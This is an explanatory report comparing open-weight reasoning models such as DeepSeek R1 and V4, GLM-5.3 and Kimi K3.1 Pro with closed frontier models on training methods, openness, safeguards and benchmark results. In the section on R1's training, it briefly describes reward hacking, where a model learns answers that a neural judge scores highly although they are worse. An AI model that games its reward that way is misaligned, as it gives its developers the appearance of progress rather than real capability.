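# Open-weight reasoning models compared with closed frontier models: capability, cost and safety

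## What open-weight reasoning models are and what they are compared with

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. At the end of 2026, most of the leading open-weight reasoning models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and the strongest closed models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The gap in capability between open and closed models matters to anyone who pays for AI, because open models tend to be cheaper. It also matters to anyone worried about misuse, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied.

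### Weights, training and reasoning

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of general text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

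Post-training is all the training that follows this first pass. For reasoning models, the important part is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can check a result or run code.

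Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the time of writing, suggests how much post-training can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. Post-training presumably accounts for the gain, since the underlying model is the same, but outsiders cannot rerun the test.

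A reasoning trace is the text of a model's intermediate steps. The model may try an approach, reach a contradiction and start again. It uses its trace as input as it continues, so a longer trace gives it more rounds of computation and somewhere to keep partial results. Users can often set how much reasoning the model does. The programmer Simon Willison ran Kimi K3.1 Pro at each of its three reasoning levels and saved the trace to a separate file (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI, by contrast, showed users of o1, its first reasoning model, only a summary of the trace, partly for competitive reasons. Traces are useful for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

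A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks of weights, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of this type, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The active parameters, here under 4% of the total, largely determine how much arithmetic each token takes. The model still needs enough memory for all its parameters, because the next token may use any block. Even at one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 2.8 terabytes, so although anyone may download it, far fewer people own machines that can run it.

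### Open weights are not open source

Most open-weight reasoning models are not open source, although people often use that term for all of them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term for models whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate the work. Olmo 3, a reasoning model that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2025, meets that standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because much, but not all, of their data is public. Lambert, following a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, treats openness as a spectrum.

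The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, released a definition for AI in October 2024, hoping, as *Open Source AI Discovery* puts it, to anchor the term in clear standards. Besides weights and code, it requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser went through sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that ships this data recipe. (The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside the finding are the Initiative's older ones for software, which do not mention training data at all. The data requirement comes from the 2024 definition.)

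Kimi K3 is a fair example of what developers release. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently. Other people can therefore run and modify Kimi K3, but they cannot rebuild it or look up whether a particular test's questions were in its training data. That second limit will matter for almost every score in the comparison.

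OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the meaning of open source in AI is still unresolved, that the 2024 definition lacks sufficient support, and that people now say "open weight" instead. Licences also vary. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them freely as long as they keep the notice. Kimi K3 has a custom licence that requires companies selling access to the model to get a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold. Lambert adds that much of this has not been tested in court.

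### Who controls a model that is served, and one that is downloaded

When a developer serves a model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and every prompt passes through those machines. The developer can filter prompts and answers, keep records, ban an account, pass a request to a different model, or replace the model with a new version. The customer controls the prompt and a few settings. Downloading the weights gives the user nearly all of the developer's control. The user chooses the hardware and software, keeps the prompts private, can train the model further, and can keep the same version for as long as they want. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that cost and this kind of control are driving adoption.

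Many users rent an open-weight model from its developer or a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The host then has the same powers as the developer of a closed model, except that a dissatisfied customer can use the same model elsewhere.

This difference in control divides safeguards into two levels. System-level safeguards are protections around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, and they work only where someone controls access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has an elaborate set. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics, which happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. The current versions keep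 this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the version for everyone, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Model-level safeguards are in the weights themselves. The usual one is training a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the ability in place but makes the model less likely to use it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot took a different approach, cutting hacking data before it released the weights so that the model would have less hacking ability to begin with. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it unusual for a launch post to describe such a reduction frankly. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model-level safeguards too, but can also train them away.

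Closed models have both safety training and real-time safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses the two separately when reviewing OpenAI's safety documentation for its newest models. A safety test of a closed service therefore usually measures both together, while a test of downloaded weights measures only what is in the file.

### From o1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI released o1, a closed model, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained largely by reinforcement learning, and put the weights online. The research group Epoch AI judged at the time that R1 rivalled o1 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its work on the subject). But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that the open models of summer 2026 are the first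 real breakout.

Before 2025, the open models that people talked about were almost always Meta's Llamas. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that by February 2026 they all came from China. American companies also released open models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, so "open" and "closed" describe models better than companies. But the large releases of 2026 were mostly Chinese: Z.ai's GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Moonshot's own service on 23 October, and its weights followed on 4 November. Maier pointed out that during those twelve days Moonshot only intended the model to be open-weight, and nobody outside the company could check its numbers.

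The most common way to state the gap between open-weight and closed models is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model reaching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated the gap using a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323; its weights had come out two days before.

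Fable 5.2 does not lead on every benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, first on their benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They rated it poor at software engineering, however. They also tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which they called impressive progress for Google but overrated. The "closed frontier" is a handful of models with different strengths, so how far behind the open models are depends partly on which of these a study picks.

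### Why the comparison is hard

Developers revise benchmarks, so scores on different versions cannot be compared directly. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which sets a model programming tasks on a command line. Its improved successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 on version 4.0, which has different tasks. Using one old test for every model does not solve the problem because, as Cloutier and colleagues argue, each benchmark is a product of its era. Artificial Analysis also replaces some of the tests in its main composite index from version to version, so Raschka used a second index from the firm, which is meant for comparisons over time. In October the main index put Kimi K3.1 Pro two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but on the second index Fable 5.1 was at least level with it.

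An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. In Mozilla's review, which mostly uses vendors' own figures, Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites and was within a point of OpenAI's Sol on terminal tasks, but it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 92-point lead means winning about 63% of them. Someone who wants a website built would therefore choose differently from someone who wants a legal memo. Lambert, who would rather not average at all, thinks the main index makes open models look somewhat better than they are, but doesn't offer a better measure.

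Filters also complicate comparisons, because a safeguard may hand some of a test's questions to a weaker model, and whoever runs the test has to decide how to count them. Mozilla notes that the index scores for Fable 5 and Sol are for the deployed systems, including fallbacks. That is the right figure for a customer, who will get the fallback too, but it can understate what the model itself can do. Testers can instead leave those questions out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and that OpenAI noted Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. It is hard to say whether leaving out those tasks helped or hurt Fable without knowing how it would have done on them. Downloaded models avoid this problem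 because they have no fallback unless the user adds one.

The same open weights can behave differently depending on who hosts them. A host may round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, format prompts slightly differently, shorten the text the model can take in, or add hidden instructions. Developers can also make mistakes when hosting their own models. When users complained of odd behaviour from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Lambert thought that implementation errors on Alibaba's own service might, debatably, have caused some of it. A score from one host is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on another, and a careful test records which copy and reasoning level it used.

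Lastly, outsiders can test only publicly available models. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the best open model is further behind the best existing model than any public test can show. These problems affect the kinds of evidence below to different degrees.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
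| Developers' reports | How a developer trained its model, and the scores it got under its own settings | Whether anyone else would get the same scores |
| Independent tests | How several models do on the same tasks under the same conditions | How they do on work unlike those tasks |
| Composite indices and lags | The rough size of the gap, and its trend | Strengths in particular fields; unreleased models |
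| Cost accounts | Prices, and the computing cost of a given training run | The whole bill, with staff and failed experiments |
| Tests of hacking and biology capability | Whether a model can do things an attacker would need | Whether attackers will use it, and with what result |
| Tests of refusals and manipulation | How often one particular setup resists the prompts tried | How it resists other prompts, or the same model in another setup |
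| Experiments on altered models | What someone with the weights can remove or add, and with how much effort | How many people actually do it |
| Records of use | Which models people choose on services that publish figures | Private use on people's own machines |

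## What developers report about their own models

Developers' technical reports describe how they trained a model, while their launch posts and model cards mostly list its scores. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 is unusually detailed. The company posted it as a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September.

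### Reinforcement learning on a base model

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The base model had been pretrained on general text but not post-trained. DeepSeek first used it to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. Companies normally begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that human examples would narrow the range of approaches the model tried. In a short template, DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason.

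Simple programs then scored the answers. In mathematics, a correct final answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. In programming, the programs ran the code against test cases. Using the tags properly also earned a reward, with equal weight. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them. It also decided against using a second neural network as the judge, because over a long training run a model tends to find bad answers that such a judge rates highly, a problem known as reward hacking.

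To turn these rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times (16 times, in R1-Zero's training), and the algorithm compares the reward for each answer, r_i, with the rewards for the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std is the standard deviation, and A_i is the answer's "advantage", or how much better it did than the model's other attempts. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in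 proportion to their advantages.

If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so the method reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

The full formula also keeps the model from changing too abruptly. It limits how much the algorithm can gain from shifting a token's probability in a single update, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory and computing than PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. In DeepSeek's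 comparison on a small model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. In one trace, the model stops partway through its algebra and starts again, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment".

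DeepSeek presents these habits as something the model developed by itself, and nobody wrote them into the rewards. But a change of settings probably explains part of what looks like a spontaneous discovery. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

### From R1-Zero to R1

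R1-Zero was not a pleasant model to use. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek fixed this by alternating supervised training with more reinforcement learning:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite more in the same way. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples.
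2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated the R1-Zero method with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language. In a trial on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered the programming score.
3. **A larger supervised stage.** The model from stage 2 wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
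4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek did use neural networks as judges, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It had seen the reward from such a judge keep rising while the model got worse at programming.

DeepSeek started stage 3 from the base model, according to the settings in *DeepSeek-R1*, but a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes the stage as further training of the stage 2 model. If DeepSeek did start from the base model, what the stage 2 model had learned reached the final R1 only through those 800,000 written examples.

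DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. All the scores are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
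| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training the model to imitate a few thousand clearly written examples lowered its AIME score by 19 points. That score recovered after two more training stages, but its score on the Chinese mathematics olympiad never fully did. The later stages mostly made the model more useful. The final R1 is barely better than R1-Zero on AIME but far better at editing code and answering ordinary requests.

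The rewriting in stage 1 also affects how to interpret R1's traces. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 usually writes "I" because DeepSeek thought users would prefer it. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to DeepSeek's own engineering.

Finally, DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. This method, called distillation, is much simpler than the recipe above because the small model only has to imitate finished solutions. DeepSeek reports that the resulting models reasoned better than Alibaba's and Meta's own instruction-tuned versions. Once someone has published a good set of reasoning traces, others can get a fair amount of the benefit without running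 the reinforcement learning.

### R1's scores beside o1's

The abstract of the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* claimed that R1 performed comparably to o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's figures mostly support this. DeepSeek-V3, in the first column below, has the same base model as R1 but conventional post-training. The Codeforces figures are ratings on the scale the programming-contest site uses for people, and the rest are percentages.

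| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of running the model itself, because it found OpenAI's service hard to reach from mainland China. The two models may therefore have had different prompts and limits. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so R1's lead on it is about a fifth of a problem. Outside mathematics and programming, o1 scored higher than R1 on a test of graduate-level science (75.7% to 71.5%) and much higher on obscure facts (47.0% to 30.1%).

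R1 performs far better than DeepSeek-V3 in contests but only modestly better in real software work. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take a long time to check, which slows the training. Developers in 2026 put much of their effort into this kind of task.

R1's training data may have included some of the test problems. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, including about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it admits that this misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may have leaked. A contest held after the training is a better check. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0. R1 had therefore not simply memorised old contests, although o1 was now slightly ahead.

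### What others can repeat, and what reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for the *Nature* version, which is rare for an AI company, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Such an examination can confirm a model's scores, but confirming the recipe requires training another model. DeepSeek published the algorithm, the main settings and the weights, but only samples of the training data, so another laboratory can follow the procedure but cannot repeat the exact run. DeepSeek itself applied the R1-Zero method to a second base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and used GRPO again in 2026. The researcher Huan Sun called R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Influence is weaker evidence than replication, but the method would probably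 have had little influence if it had failed for other researchers.

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a model. Some think it adds new abilities, while others think it mostly makes the model reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally. This matters for the comparison with closed models because, if post-training only draws out abilities the base model already has, an open developer with a weaker base model will eventually reach a limit that better post-training can't overcome.

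R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% on AIME fits both the view that reinforcement learning makes a model's good attempts more common and the view that it teaches the model something new. A base model with that score might solve every problem on about one attempt in six, and reinforcement learning could take it almost to 100% without teaching it anything new. A different base model with the same score might solve a sixth of the problems every time and the rest never, so it would have to learn something new to improve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the first model would solve nearly all of them at least once, while the second would still solve only a sixth. Comparing a base model with its trained version over many attempts is therefore a much better test than comparing single-attempt scores.

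DeepSeek reports only R1's half of that comparison. R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts, but the table comparing R1 with its base model leaves the base model's AIME entry blank. DeepSeek also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning, and found that a majority vote over 64 attempts raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. But GPT-4o is not R1's base model, and a majority vote misses a correct answer if a wrong one appears more often. The experiment shows that voting is a poor substitute for reasoning, but it cannot show that R1's base model lacked the ability to solve these problems.

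The rest of DeepSeek's evidence tends to support the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. DeepSeek concludes that base models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power unlock it. Although R1-Zero had no supervised stage, its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this training let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. The GRPO formula also supports this view, since a problem that the model never solves has no effect on the weights.

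Still, that limit applies to each step, not to the whole run. As a model gets better at easy problems, it may start to solve a few harder ones, which then become useful for training. After thousands of steps, it could solve problems that the base model would almost never have got right. Whether this is a new ability or a better use of old ones is partly a matter of definition, particularly when the change is that the model now checks its work and tries again.

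### What developers claimed in 2026

The developers of the leading open-weight models still rely on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but they have added a good deal to it. For V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work, first on supervised examples and then with GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company then used distillation to merge more than ten of these specialists into a single student model. The student writes its own attempts, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. The student therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes, whereas the small models distilled from R1 only imitated finished solutions.

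When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in the spring, it put the model slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests and estimated that it trailed the best closed models by three to six months. *DeepSeek V4*, a web page that reproduces the company's tables, lists a Codeforces rating of 3206, which would rank 23rd among human contestants, but also a score of 57.9% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek made a stronger claim in August. In the model card for the official release, copied in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, it calls the model "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available".

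Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 in June were mainly about other open models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that the company presented it as the highest-ranked open model on three tests of long programming jobs. GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training and says that it left the base model unchanged. In a blog post that Constellation Research quotes, Z.ai explained where the extra training went: into practice tasks that resemble real units of expert work more than coding exercises. The card gives these scores, with Claude Fable 5 measured as customers get it, fallback model included:

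| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, rating) | 1508 | 1769 | 1743 | 1730 |

If the statement about the base model is right, post-training alone added over 20 points on DeepSWE in about two months. Among the 2026 models, this is the clearest example of how much a developer can gain without a new base, although it doesn't show whether the base model already had the ability. Outsiders can't fully verify the claim, because they can compare the two sets of weights but can't see everything Z.ai trained on in between. Several of the card's footnotes also give test settings only for GLM-5.3, so it isn't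 clear that GLM-5.2 was always tested under the same conditions.

Moonshot AI claimed in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". Its main example was Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which it reported scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. It also described a task in which the model took a simulated human that collapsed within seconds and got it to walk for 11.2 seconds. This demonstration shows that the task is possible, but not how often the model would succeed at similar ones.

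### Choosing the tests, the settings and the rivals

These companies could report only accurate figures and still make their models look better than they are, most simply through their choice of tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.3 is within a point of the best model in Z.ai's table. On the much harder version 3.0, it scored 28.3% and the best model scored 34.6%. Z.ai published both results, but a shorter launch post could have included only the first. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek's report had left out.

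Settings can affect scores even more. V4 Pro solved 9.2% of one set of hard mathematics problems with no written reasoning and 90.2% at its maximum reasoning level. In ExploitGym, a test of developing working attacks on software, Z.ai counted time toward the limit using each model's typical speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. That is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker could do in two hours, but it gave GLM-5.3 nearly three times as many tokens to work with. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36, and some of that gap is presumably due to speed.

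Z.ai also changed the rules of some tests. In two of them, it replaced automatic cheating checks, which had rejected honest solutions, with inspection by a language model. Z.ai disclosed this change, which may well have made the tests fairer, but the scores are not strictly comparable with scores from the original versions. Some other results on the card come from third parties and deserve more weight, such as the GDPval-AA ratings, which Artificial Analysis produced.

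Developers' comparisons can omit rival models for mundane technical reasons. DeepSeek left gaps in its V4 tables for two Chinese competitors because their services were too busy to respond, and it dropped GPT-5.4 from its tests of very long documents because many requests to that model failed. Comparisons can also become outdated within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than a month after Moonshot claimed to be ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

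GLM-5.3's scores, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, came out before its weights. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to finish safety work, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Four days after the launch, the software company noze found no weights on the usual download sites, as it reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026). The model was also missing from the public leaderboard of CyberGym, a hacking test on which Z.ai had claimed a top score. Z.ai has since released the weights.

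## Independent tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning

An outside tester can give every model the same tasks under the same conditions, which developers can't always do with their rivals' models. CAISI has done this for several Chinese open-weight models, and its reports are useful as a series because they repeat many of the same tests. It published evaluations of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

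CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own cloud servers. It reached the closed models through cloud services. For the July capability tests, it used versions without their usual filters so that refusals would not lower the scores. The table combines CAISI's May results with those in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The figures are percentages rounded to whole numbers, and a dash means CAISI gave no result. GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and the Opus models are Anthropic's.

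| Test | Questions | V4 Pro (open) | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 97 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
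| FrontierScience (science) | public | 74 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 80 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | public | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench (programming) | held-out | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 61 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46 | – | – | 63 | – | 79 |

### Mathematics and science

The three mathematics tests use contest problems for strong high-school students. OTIS-AIME 2025, for example, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference of less than half a problem. On 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament (SMT), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, between Opus 4.8 at 95.7% and GPT-5.5 at 98.7%. The margins of error are mostly around one percentage point, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

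The wording of the prompt affected scores more than most of the differences between models did. CAISI used a format supplied by Z.ai, in which the model gives an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in that answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without this format.

The models of 2025 did differ in contest mathematics. In CAISI's December evaluation, DeepSeek's R1 scored 58.3% on OTIS-AIME, Kimi K2 Thinking 84.3% and GPT-5 91.9%, but Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on the Stanford problems, 93.1% to 91.8%. Open models have since caught up on these kinds of problems, or at least come close enough that these tests can't detect a difference.

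The science results are similar. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions that need graduate-level knowledge. That is about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. CAISI also used short-answer questions from FrontierScience, written at the level of international science olympiads, and GLM-5.2 scored about five points below both models. Each of those FrontierScience scores has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap may be real but is not well established.

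Research problems are a better test for differences because they are much harder and nobody knows the answers in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, states that in any network that stays in one piece whichever single link you remove, you can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Proving this takes a complete argument that covers infinitely many networks, while a model answering a contest problem only has to produce the right number.

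The proof shows what one closed model could do on one problem, with however much computing power OpenAI chose to use. It doesn't show that an open model would have failed. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same list of unsolved problems and the same amount of computing power, and would count failures as well as successes. High contest scores can't replace this comparison, because two models that both solve 98% of contest problems could still differ greatly at research.

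### Programming

SWE-Bench Verified is a public benchmark made from real problems reported in twelve widely used software projects. The model gets the project's code and a problem report, and has to change the code so that it passes the relevant tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%.

CAISI built PortBench and has kept its tasks private. The model must rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the original. A model gets partial credit for the share of tests its version passes, so its score isn't the percentage of tools it rewrote successfully. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, a gap of 36 points, compared with six on the public test.

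GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by much more on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. Scores bunch together near the top of a scale, which can hide real differences, but this explains only a little of the contrast. When the percentages are converted to odds of success, GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and about five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench.

The PortBench results raise the suspicion that open models have trained on the public test's problems or similar ones, but closed models show the same pattern. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 79% to 87%, while its score on PortBench stayed at about 60%. Opus 4.8 also scores six points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench, which is private. Either several developers, including developers of closed models, have trained on material like SWE-Bench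 Verified, or the two tests measure different skills.

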